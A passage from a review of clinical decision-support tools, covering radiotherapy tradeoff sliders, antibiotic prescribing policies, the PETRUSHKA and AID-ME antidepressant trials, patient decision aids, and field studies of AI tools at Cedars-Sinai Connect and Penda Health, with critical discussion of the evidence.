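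The average rectal dose fell from 29.0 to 25.3 Gy at one hospital and from 30.1 to 28.3 Gy at the other, but the high-dose region fitted the target less closely. An oncologist and a planner at each hospital compared the automated plans with the original ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the automated plan for 18 of 20 patients at the first hospital and 13 of 20 at the second, and the original plan for three patients across both hospitals.

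This is stronger evidence of preference than Müller and colleagues found, but it does not show how much the sliders contributed. The automated planner optimised each plan more consistently than people did, and might have done as well if the developers had chosen the balance by trial and error. Using one balance for everyone also means that it can't be adjusted to suit each patient. Wheeler and colleagues recommend comparing their method with exploring the tradeoffs separately for each patient.

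Planning software has improved since these three studies, so their doses and times are now mainly of historical interest, but their findings about preferences are less likely to become outdated.

### Aims and limits instead of weights

Clinicians may find it easier to say what dose they want than to choose a weight for each goal. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for exploring tradeoffs, explains a 1982 method based on this idea. The user states a desired level for each goal, the software finds an optimal solution close to those levels, and the user revises the levels after seeing the solution.

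*ALMo* (Chen, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to brachytherapy for cervical cancer, in which doctors place a radioactive source in or beside the tumour. The patient is under anaesthetic during planning, so speed matters. For each goal, the clinician sets an aim, the level they would like, and a limit that the plan must not cross. For the bladder, the usual aim is at most 5.13 Gy, and the limit is 6.01 Gy.

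The software converts each result into a utility score, which is 0 at the limit and 1 at the aim. It rules out any plan that crosses a limit. Improvements beyond the aim count for less, and eventually for nothing. For example, suppose the clinician wants at least 95% of the target to get the full dose and will not accept less than 90%. If improvements beyond the aim count half as much, the scores are:

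| Target that gets the full dose | Utility |
|---|---|
| 89% | Ruled out |
| 90% | 0 |
| 92.5% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 1 |
| 97.5% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1.5 |

Going from 90% to 95% is worth twice as much as going from 95% to 100%. Once a plan reaches the aim, the software is therefore more likely to protect the bladder than to keep improving the tumour dose.

ALMo creates its own starting plan by raising the dose until one organ reaches its aim. It then computes a library of plans, each giving the tumour as much dose as possible without exceeding the dose limits set for the organs. This method can find plans that no weight would pick. In the earlier example, with a cap of 28 Gy on the rectum, plan A would exceed the cap, and the equal blend of plans A and B would be better than plan B.

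The clinician sees only a few plans from the library. The software has no information about how the clinician would weigh the goals, so it searches for a shortlist that would suit many preferences. Suppose plan P scores 1.0 for someone who puts the tumour first but 0.5 for someone who puts the organs first, plan R has the reverse scores, and plan Q scores 0.9 for both. If the shortlist had room for only one plan, Q would be the safest choice. The clinician can then change the aims and limits to get a new shortlist.

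The evaluation was small and used only past cases. For each of 20 patients, one clinician picked the best of three ALMo plans and graded it against the plan the patient had received. Three of the chosen plans were major improvements, ten were minor improvements and seven had minor deficiencies. The 13 improvements make up the reported success rate of 65%. Chen, Dullerud and colleagues also planned treatment for five other patients from start to finish in an average of 17.6 minutes. They cite 30 to 90 minutes for conventional planning, but they have not yet tested ALMo with a patient under anaesthetic.

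### Software that learns from each adjustment

Active-MoSH, developed by much of the same Stanford team, is designed to infer a clinician's preferences from how they change these settings. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) call the aims "soft bounds" and the limits "hard bounds" in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*.

Suppose a clinician sets the minimum tumour coverage at 90%, sees that every plan gives the bladder too much dose, and lowers the minimum to 88%. The algorithm treats both entries as imprecise reports of the minimum the clinician wants. If it gives them equal weight, its new estimate is 89%. It also treats the change as a sign that the clinician is most interested in the displayed plans closest to the new minimum, and updates its estimate of how the clinician weighs the goals. It then shows new plans, and the clinician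 changes one more setting.

A clinician who moves a slider out of curiosity could therefore steer the search towards plans they do not want. Another part of the algorithm searches just beyond the current limits to avoid missing good options. If a slightly higher bladder dose would allow much better tumour coverage, it can show the clinician a plan with that tradeoff.

In the main user study, 21 online workers chose magazine cover images that balanced realism against vivid colour, a task unrelated to medicine. They rated their trust in Active-MoSH at 4.50 out of 5, compared with 3.50 to 4.00 for methods in which they ranked images or compared pairs. They also said it took more effort (3.75, compared with 2.25 to 3.00).

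In the medical test, one expert planned treatment for three past patients with cervical cancer, with 30 minutes for each. The researchers scored each plan on six goals, with the clinician-approved plan set at 1. The expert averaged 1.11 with Active-MoSH and about 0.8 with the ranking and comparison methods. For one patient, the expert's plan raised tumour coverage from 95.6% to 96.0% and lowered the bladder dose from 4.58 to 4.36 Gy. The score weighted all six goals equally, which may not reflect what a particular patient needs. One expert is also too few to show how clinicians in general would use the system.

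### Effectiveness against saving reserve antibiotics

Radiotherapy suits these interfaces unusually well because software can calculate the doses before treatment, whereas for most drugs it can only predict the chance that the drug will work.

In *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues studied antibiotics for urinary infections in women. Doctors have to prescribe before the laboratory can test which drugs will work. Second-line antibiotics, such as ciprofloxacin, are more likely to work, but overusing them helps resistant bacteria spread. The junior doctor and the supervisor disagreed over the same tradeoff when treating the man with a kidney infection.

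One of their methods gives each drug a score:

score = ω × chance that the drug works + (1 − ω) if it is a first-line drug

Suppose a first-line drug has an 85% chance of working and ciprofloxacin has a 95% chance. If ω is 0.88, the first-line drug scores 0.868 and ciprofloxacin 0.836, so the software recommends the first-line drug. If ω is 0.95, the scores are 0.858 and 0.903, and it recommends ciprofloxacin. Varying ω produces a range of prescribing policies that a clinician or hospital could choose from.

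Boominathan and colleagues tested their policies on 3,941 past urine samples from two Boston hospitals. The laboratory had tested every sample against all four drugs, so the researchers knew whether each alternative would have worked against the bacteria. The sepsis researchers lacked this information. The table gives two policies from a related method that uses the same tradeoff.

| Prescriber | Drug did not match the infection | Second-line drug |
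|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Policy that favours effectiveness | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Policy that favours saving reserve drugs | 10.7% | 0.9% |

Both policies would have done better than the doctors on both goals. For every 1,000 patients, switching from the first policy to the second would avoid 295 second-line prescriptions but lead to 18 more ineffective prescriptions, or about 16 avoided for each extra ineffective one.

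No clinician used these policies, so the study cannot show which one doctors would choose or whether they would follow it. The doctors may also have had reasons to avoid a drug that the scoring did not account for, such as an allergy. Deciding who should control the setting is also difficult, because each patient benefits from the drug most likely to work, while the harm from resistance falls largely on other people. If every doctor could move the slider for every patient, most might move it towards effectiveness, so a hospital might prefer to set ω itself. Side effects are different, because the patient's own view of them should count for most.

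### Whether exploration moves the anchor

Even when an exploration interface doesn't recommend a single treatment, someone has to decide which goals have a slider, where each slider starts and how far it can move. Any of these choices could influence the clinician, but no published experiment seems to have tested this directly by giving clinicians different starting plans or slider ranges for the same patient.

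Research outside medicine gives some reason for concern about anchoring. Buchanan and Corner (1997), in *The effects of anchoring in interactive MCDM solution methods*, studied it in two interactive methods for a problem with three goals. Their experiment is the closest to the one clinicians need. Rezaei (2020), in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, found anchoring among university students using two methods of setting weights. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* reports an experiment with 320 people in which an analyst's starting point could change the values people gave.

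The range of a slider might have a similar effect. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* reports four experiments in which a range, such as a price of $800 to $1,200, anchored people's judgements, as a single number did. A physician may regard a rectal dose of 25 Gy as moderate on a slider that runs from 20 to 30 Gy, but the same dose would look high on one that runs from 10 to 26 Gy.

Sliders could also weaken anchoring by making it easy to move away from the starting plan. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes a model in which anchoring is strongest when each adjustment takes a lot of time and mistakes carry no penalty. A display that updates instantly shortens each adjustment, and clinicians have good reason to avoid mistakes. But a doctor whose patient is under anaesthetic may still stop at the first acceptable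 plan.

The prostate study by Wheeler and colleagues contains an indirect sign of anchoring. Both hospitals chose a balance fairly close to their existing practice, although the sliders offered much lower rectal doses. In a later demonstration with patients from one hospital, a different setting lowered the average rectal dose by a further 8.7 Gy, but the dose was less even across the target and fit less tightly around it. Wheeler and colleagues attribute the hospitals' choices to sensible caution about changing treatment for everyone. The developers had also used each hospital's existing plans to guide the balance, which could have kept the new plans close to the existing ones.

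A starting plan can affect the result even if it has no psychological effect on the planner. In the head and neck study, planners followed the same rule each time, but the left parotid received an average of 16.7 Gy when they started from the original plan and 15.0 Gy when they started from the best automated one. The software had searched for alternatives around each starting plan, so the planners had different options. An automated starting plan may improve the clinician's options and also give the clinician a new anchor.

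Goals without a slider are easy to neglect. Miguel-Chumacero and colleagues used sliders for the parotids, spinal cord and other structures, but not for the remaining healthy tissue. In the plans with the lowest parotid doses, the volume of the body that received at least half the prescribed dose was about 11% larger than in the original plans. The researchers suggest adding a goal for the remaining healthy tissue.

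Similarly, Cristoforetti and colleagues add a goal for robustness, which is how well a plan withstands movement such as breathing. Planners usually handle robustness separately. In data from patients with lung cancer, making a plan more robust increased the dose to healthy organs. A physician without a slider for robustness would not see this tradeoff, but clinicians have not yet tested whether seeing it changes their choice of plan.

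Anchoring would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could give physicians the same set of plans for the same patient but randomly start the sliders at either a high or a low rectal dose. If the starting doses were 9 Gy apart and the final doses averaged 3 Gy apart, a third of the initial difference would have remained after the physicians explored the plans. Using the same plans would separate the effect of the starting position from the effect of having different options.

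## Trials of tools that weigh patients' preferences

A radiotherapy planner who adjusts a plan with a slider has to guess how much the patient would mind a dry mouth. Studies of these slider interfaces scored the plans but did not follow patients. In depression research, by contrast, one tool asks patients which side effects they most want to avoid, and two randomised trials have measured whether patients do better when software helps their clinician choose a treatment.

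### How PETRUSHKA ranks antidepressants

PETRUSHKA is a website that a patient and a clinician use together when the patient is about to start an antidepressant. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*. The clinician can first exclude drugs that would be unsafe for the patient. The patient then picks the side effects they most want to avoid, or skips the question. For each of three drugs, the screen shows the predicted chance of each side effect the patient picked and a row of dots for how strongly the tool recommends the drug. It hides the drugs' names until the patient and clinician have chosen one, which makes it hard to choose out of habit. The process takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes*.

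The developers used the records of 187,757 English patients taking fluoxetine to predict how someone with a given age, medical history and severity of depression would do on that drug. They then adjusted this prediction for the other drugs, using clinical trials to estimate how much better or worse each one does. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of stopping fluoxetine within eight weeks, or odds of 1 to 4, and the trials give another drug an odds ratio of 0.8. The odds of stopping that drug are then 0.8 to 4, or a 17% chance. For a patient with a 40% chance of stopping fluoxetine, the same calculation gives 35%.

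The other drug ranks higher for both patients because the tool uses the same odds ratio for everyone. It predicts side effects in much the same way, so a patient's age or medical history changes the size of these risks but not how the drugs rank on each one. To predict symptoms, however, the tool uses individual data from 130 trials with about 40,000 participants, and the difference between two drugs can depend on the patient's age, sex and initial symptoms.

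The tool ranks the drugs by an overall score from 0 to 1. Symptoms, the chance of stopping the drug and side effects each count for a third of the score, and the patient's answers determine how the side-effect third is divided among particular side effects. The example below uses two invented drugs, with 1 as the best value on each measure.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Relief of symptoms | 0.6 | 0.6 |
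| Staying on the drug | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Avoiding weight gain | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Avoiding sexual problems | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If a patient assigns 80% of the importance of side effects to weight gain and 20% to sexual problems, drug A scores 0.55 overall and drug B scores 0.63, so the tool ranks B first. If the patient reverses those percentages, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.53.

Patients cannot change the one-third weights. Someone who would accept almost any side effect to recover gets the same balance between symptoms and side effects as someone with milder depression who could not bear to gain weight. The outcomes also overlap because people often stop a drug over its side effects, so side effects probably count for more than a third in practice.

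### What happened to the patients

*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, March 2026) reports a trial of 540 adults with depression at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK. They were randomly assigned to PETRUSHKA, the decision-support system, or to usual care, in which clinicians chose the drug as they normally would. The main analysis included 493 patients.

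By eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking the drug, compared with 27% of the usual-care group (adjusted relative risk 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). Side effects explain more than half of this 10-point gap, since 9% of the PETRUSHKA group and 16% of the usual-care group stopped because of them. Some of those who stopped switched to another antidepressant.

In PETRUSHKA, 83% of patients with the tool continued their drug, compared with 73% without it. Patients with the tool were therefore about 14% more likely to continue and about 40% less likely to stop. ISRCTN's *End of Trial Report* (2026), a summary for the public, wrongly describes them as "around 40% more likely to continue".

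Symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group averaged 7.1 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and the usual-care group averaged 9.2. The adjusted difference was 1.92 points (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 3.06). Anxiety scores, on a scale from 0 to 21, were 4.6 in the PETRUSHKA group and 5.8 in the usual-care group. Both groups had improved a great deal from an average depression score of 16.6 at the start.

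The two groups took very different drugs. Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) lists the three most common in each.

| PETRUSHKA group | Share | Usual-care group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtazapine | 29% | Sertraline | 52% |
| Escitalopram | 28% | Citalopram | 15% |
| Vortioxetine | 24% | Fluoxetine | 9% |

Sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine made up 76% of prescriptions in usual care but at most 19% in the PETRUSHKA group, where the other three drugs accounted for 81%. Random assignment made the groups similar, so the tool probably changed the drug for at least 57% of patients. Clinicians in the vignette experiment on antidepressants took the software's advice much less often.

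However, clinicians in the trial had less freedom to ignore the tool. The patient and clinician were to agree on a drug from the tool's shortlist of three, according to the trial's registration (reproduced in Syfrah, 2022). The trial's abstract does not report how often they chose the top suggestion.

### Why patients might have stayed on the drug

The patients knew whether the tool had helped to choose their drug. A patient who has told a doctor which side effects matter most, and then hears that a drug suits them, may put up with nausea that would make another patient stop taking it. Knowing could also have affected how patients rated their symptoms. Psychiatric News reports that assessors who did not know which group a patient was in found no significant difference in symptoms at either eight or 24 weeks.

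Missing data also weaken the results for symptoms. Only 129 patients in each group had a depression score at 24 weeks, fewer than half of those who entered the trial. If the missing PETRUSHKA patients were about two points worse on the depression scale than the missing usual-care patients, the difference between the groups would disappear. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge that the missing data and the lack of double blinding limit the validity of their results. The finding that more patients stayed on their drug is more reliable because it comes from 493 patients, but it could still partly reflect patients' expectations.

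Even if the whole benefit was real, the trial cannot show which part of the tool produced it. The predictions may have matched patients to drugs that suited them, or the conversation about side effects may have made patients more willing to keep taking their drugs. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani agrees that the trial could not separate these explanations and suggests a larger factorial trial. Such a trial could assign patients to get the predictions, the questions about preferences, both or neither.

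Another possible explanation is that most people find mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine easier to stay on than sertraline. If so, telling family doctors to change their usual first choice might have worked just as well, without personalisation. Testing this would require another group of patients who all started on the same well-tolerated drug.

### Family doctors and psychiatrists

The benefit appeared in primary care, where 16% of patients stopped treatment with PETRUSHKA and 28% without it. Among patients of psychiatrists, the difference was not significant, according to Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026). Cipriani and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists need the tool less because they have experience with more antidepressants.

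That is plausible, but the trial provides almost no evidence for it. Subtracting the primary-care patients from the totals leaves only 33 patients of psychiatrists. Of the 15 with the tool, 5 stopped, compared with 3 of the 18 without it. These numbers are too small to show whether the tool helped psychiatrists, made no difference or made things worse.

In a second interview, HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani says using the tool is much better than a non-specialist's clinical judgement. The trial compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, and had no group in which the tool chose alone, so it supports a narrower claim. Cipriani also warns against trusting any such tool automatically, since its predictions may not hold for patients unlike those in the original data.

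### Preferences against biomarkers

The psychiatrist Gregory Simon wrote an editorial to accompany the trial, titled *Picking antidepressants—patient preferences beat biomarkers*. A biomarker is a biological measurement, such as a genetic variant or a pattern on a brain scan, that might predict which drug will work. In the passages that Psychiatric Times quotes, Simon says that early research on personalising depression treatment produced "decades of disappointment". Neither types of depression nor biomarkers reliably predicted how patients would respond to particular drugs. Simon supports asking about preferences, despite the trial's methodological problems, because it adds little cost and hardly delays treatment.

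Asking patients about their preferences is worthwhile because a patient who dreads weight gain has a good reason to prefer one drug over another, even if nobody can predict which will work better. But the trial did not test any biomarkers, and it did not test preferences separately from the predictions, so the evidence does not fully support the editorial's title. Ostinelli and colleagues see genetic information as a possible addition to later versions of PETRUSHKA, which would then use both preferences and biomarkers.

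Patients do not necessarily respond better to a treatment they prefer. The Carlat Report's *Patient preference not a good predictor of treatment response* describes a trial that randomly assigned 80 patients with depression to escitalopram or cognitive behavioural therapy. Their preference between the two did not influence whether they recovered. This is compatible with PETRUSHKA's results at eight weeks, when more patients were still taking their drug than in usual care, but their symptoms were no better. Patients may tolerate a preferred drug for longer without their depression improving any faster.

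### The AID-ME trial

An earlier trial tested software that ranks treatments only by the predicted chance of recovery, without asking about side effects. Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, reported it in 2025. The software had three parts:

- a record of patients' answers to questionnaires about their symptoms;
- a guideline module, which suggested what to do next at each visit, including standard doses;
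- a deep-learning model, trained on 9,042 patients from earlier studies, which estimated the chance of remission with each of eight antidepressants and two combinations.

The researchers randomly assigned clinicians instead of patients (a cluster trial) to keep the software from influencing the comparison group. Clinicians in the comparison group received the questionnaire results and training in the same guidelines, which made the test more demanding than a comparison with ordinary care. The patients and the people who rated their symptoms did not know which group they were in, so the trial avoided PETRUSHKA's main weakness.

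After 12 weeks of treatment or at their last assessment, 12 of the 42 patients (28.6%) whose clinicians had the software were in remission, compared with none of the 19 in the other group (p = 0.01). Average depression scores fell by 12.0 points with the software and 4.9 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

The remission result is fragile because it depends on none of the 19 patients in the comparison group reaching remission. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of them, or roughly two patients, to do so. If the true rate was 10%, there was a 14% chance that none would. If two had reached remission, the same statistical test would have given a p-value of about 0.19.

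The trial was small because it ran out of money after delays caused by the pandemic. Clinicians knew whether they had the software when they recruited patients. Those with it recruited 53 patients and the others 21, so the clinicians with the software may have been more enthusiastic or chosen different kinds of patients. Many of the researchers, including Benrimoh, worked for or owned shares in the company that makes the software.

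Clinicians opened the software less as the trial went on, and hardly looked at the AI's predictions after the first visit.

| Visit | Logged in | Opened the guideline module | Opened the AI's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88% | 69% | 67% |
| Week 2 | 80% | 80% | 7% |
| Weeks 4 to 6 | 74% | 74% | 0% |
| Week 8 | 71% | 68% | 3% |
| Week 12 | 56% | 47% | 0% |

The drop in the last column was mostly by design, because the model could only advise on the initial choice and could not account for a drug that had failed. It also tended to rank escitalopram first, so many clinicians would have seen the same top suggestion for different patients. If the software did help, the guideline module may have contributed more than the model, since clinicians kept using it when they had to adjust the treatment. The trial report does not give the share of clinicians who prescribed the model's top-ranked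 drug.

### The longer record of patient decision aids

For decades, researchers had been testing simpler ways to bring patients' preferences into treatment choice. One of these, the patient decision aid, is a booklet, video or website that sets out the options with their benefits and harms and helps people work out what matters most to them. Unlike PETRUSHKA, it does not have to rank the options or predict how a particular patient will do.

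*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) is the latest review of these aids by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 209 randomised trials, which covered 71 decisions and had 107,698 participants.

| Outcome | With a decision aid, compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 |
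| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely |
| Informed choice that matches the person's values | 1.75 times as likely |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference |

Using an aid during a consultation made it 1.5 minutes longer on average.

The match between patients' values and their choices is the outcome closest to what PETRUSHKA tries to improve, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for patients' knowledge. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* reports moderate confidence in this evidence because only 21 of the 209 trials provided results on the match.

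People may also choose more in line with their values without noticing any difference. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested an exercise that infers people's values from how they compare options. The exercise improved the match between values and choice, but people felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted about the decision. Asking patients whether a tool helped them is therefore a poor way to test it, just as asking clinicians was.

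Decision aids have less consistent effects on which treatment people choose. Earlier pooled trials found that slightly fewer people chose major elective surgery when they used an aid (risk ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). A separate analysis of people considering elective surgery found no overall effect on the choice of invasive treatment (0.97, 0.90 to 1.04). AusDoc's *Prostate cancer decision aids ‘make no difference’* describes a review of 19 trials in which the aids did not change how many men chose to be screened for prostate cancer.

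A decision aid can change many patients' choices without changing how many choose each treatment. Suppose 50 of 100 patients would normally choose surgery. If the aid leads ten of them to decline it and ten of the other 50 to choose it, the total is still 50, although 20 people have made a different choice. The aid has worked if all 20 new choices better match what the patients value.

The total number of patients choosing a treatment is more likely to change when most of them have overestimated its benefit. For example, if chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery cuts the risk of the cancer returning by a third, it lowers a 30% risk by ten percentage points but a 6% risk by only two. Women at either level of risk might hear that chemotherapy "cuts the risk by a third", yet those at lower risk have much less reason to accept months of side effects. In a randomised trial in 2005, Peele, Siminoff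 and colleagues gave some women individual estimates of how much further treatment would help them and others a general pamphlet. Among women with less severe tumours, those who saw the estimates were less likely to choose further treatment.

### What patient outcomes reveal and hide

In the vignette experiment on antidepressants, a choice counted as good if specialists rated it highly. The PETRUSHKA trial measured whether patients kept taking the drug, which depends on things no panel can rate from a written case, such as how a particular patient copes with nausea in the second week. The trial also covered the period after the prescription, when a clinician could still change a drug that was not working.

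But a trial like this shows little about how clinicians reasoned. Two clinics could each have 17% of patients stop their drug, even if doctors at the first always prescribe the tool's first choice while doctors and patients at the second discuss all three options and often pick the second or third. The clinics would look equally successful, but if a faulty update put an unsuitable drug at the top of the list, patients at the first clinic would be in much more danger. Researchers can plant such an error in a vignette but cannot ethically do so with real patients.

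Nor can the trial count cases of overreliance or underreliance, because a group's average outcome does not show whether any one prescription was right.

In future trials, researchers could ask every clinician to write down the drug they intend to prescribe before learning whether the patient will get the tool. The researchers could then look separately at patients whose clinicians had already planned to prescribe escitalopram, for example. If the patients in this group who used the tool stayed on escitalopram longer than those who didn't, better matching could not be the reason. The conversation about side effects would be a more likely explanation.

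## Systems in everyday use

Once a hospital or clinic adopts a system, clinicians use it on real patients, often with others waiting to be seen, and see its mistakes as often as they normally occur. A vignette experiment cannot reproduce these conditions. But in everyday use nobody knows the right answer for each patient, so researchers usually ask other doctors to judge the notes. There is also no record of what the clinician would have done without the system, so they usually compare clinicians who have it with colleagues who don't.

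### Choosing a plan that a patient will receive

In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (2021), McIntosh and colleagues tested software that plans radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The software was trained on the treatment of earlier patients at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. Physicians compared its plan with a human planner's, without knowing which was which. At first the comparison was a simulation, but later the patient received whichever plan the physician chose.

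In one study, physicians considered 89% of the software's plans acceptable overall and preferred 72% of them to the human plan (University of Toronto, 2021). They chose the software's plan in 83% of the simulated comparisons but in only 61% when the choice determined a real patient's care (p = 0.02), according to a summary by Hospital Healthcare. Planning time fell from 118 hours to 47.

McIntosh and colleagues could not fully explain the drop. They suggest that a simulation cannot reproduce everything that influences a decision when a patient's care is at stake. In a UHN hospital press release, *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it*, one of the researchers warns against assuming that laboratory results will carry over to the clinic.

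Distrust of AI probably does not explain the drop, since the physicians did not know which plan the software had made. They may have examined both plans more closely when one was about to be used, or the later patients may have been harder to plan for. The study also cannot show which choices were better, because it measured physicians' preferences, not patients' outcomes. Still, the drop is a reason to be cautious about the studies of slider interfaces, nearly all of which used patients whose treatment was already over.

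### An AI's first recommendation and the doctor's final decision

Patients of Cedars-Sinai Connect, an American virtual urgent-care clinic, answer about 25 questions in a chat before they see a doctor by video. An AI made by K Health combines the answers with the patient's record and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues compared these suggestions with the doctors' final decisions in 461 visits for common complaints such as coughs and urinary infections (*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, 2025). The AI and the doctor agreed on every point in 57% of visits. Experienced physicians then rated the recommendations of both in all the visits where they disagreed and in a sample of the others.

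| Rating | AI's first recommendation | Doctor's final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI's advantage was largest for urinary symptoms, where reviewers rated it higher in 41% of visits and the doctor higher in 9%. Doctors often treated without ordering the tests that guidelines call for, or prescribed antibiotics for viral infections. They did better than the AI when a patient's story changed between the chat and the video call, and when they could rule out the AI's diagnosis by looking at the patient. They also spared some patients needless trips to the emergency department.

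Doctors may appear to have underrelied on the AI because they did not see its suggestions. They had to scroll down to see them, and nobody knows how often they did. Zeltzer and colleagues argue that their findings therefore understate how much the AI could improve care. That depends on how doctors would have used the advice, since they might also have followed it when it was wrong. The doctor, the AI or both made an optimal recommendation in about 86% of visits, so always choosing the better recommendation could have added about nine percentage points to the AI's own score.

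K Health paid for the study, and its employees extracted data and took part in the case reviews, although academic researchers designed the study and led the interpretation. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. The comparison left out 133 visits in which the AI had low confidence about how urgent the case was and withheld its recommendations. Withholding them is sensible in a clinical system, but it means the AI was scored on cases that were easier for it, while the doctors had to treat everyone.

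### A second check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes, but only after the clinician finishes a field such as diagnosis or medication. It then shows green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician can open or ignore, or red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

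*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. It ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know who had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of visits.

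Clinicians with AI Consult made 13% fewer treatment errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 18%). The published figures imply treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it. The rates are high partly because the panel counted faults such as a missing follow-up plan as well as wrong drugs.

In the first month with the tool, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Clinicians with the tool initially left about as many visits with an unresolved red warning as those who could not see the warnings. Managers then coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues on this measure. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group that could not see the warnings.

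Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote 600 characters per visit and those without it wrote 490, and the panel saw only what they wrote. A clinician who had always told patients when to come back, but now typed it too, would appear to make fewer errors. Ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings also gives them a reason to write whatever clears the warning. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly beyond chance on whether the treatment contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and its staff helped analyse and report it.

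The panel also found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. In one reported incident, a clinician gave a woman in early pregnancy a drug that is unsafe at that stage, and the tool did not suggest a safer one. An omission error can begin this way, although the report does not record whether the clinician had relied on the tool. In another incident, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after the tool had repeatedly advised giving oxygen. The warnings did not display reliably at that early stage, so the clinician may not have seen them.

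### Better plans without clearly better outcomes

Patients in that study who responded reported similar recoveries whether or not their clinician had the tool, but about 60% could not be reached or did not respond. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial in Penda's clinics with patients' outcomes as the main measure (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days.

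Treatment failed, for example because symptoms did not resolve, in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the AI tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction could change because the two groups attended a different mix of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. Neither the raw nor the adjusted comparison shows a clear effect. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the decrease in the adjusted odds.

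An expert panel more often rated treatment plans as appropriate when clinicians had the tool (odds ratio 1.71, 95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). Better plans may not noticeably improve outcomes in primary care, where most people recover from a cough or fever even after a poor prescription. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

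The tool can still matter a great deal to one patient, even though a single case barely changes an average over thousands of patients with coughs and fevers. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow warning about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

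The trial also recorded how clinicians responded to red warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 of them and considered 92% fully or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

In these clinics, underreliance was a larger problem than overreliance. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives for using the tool, which may be why clinicians left so much good advice unused. Because 92% of the warnings were already sound, getting clinicians to act on them would help more than replacing GPT-4o with a newer model. However, the experts saw only the notes, so they may have marked down clinicians who had good reasons but did not record them.

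### Alerts that doctors override

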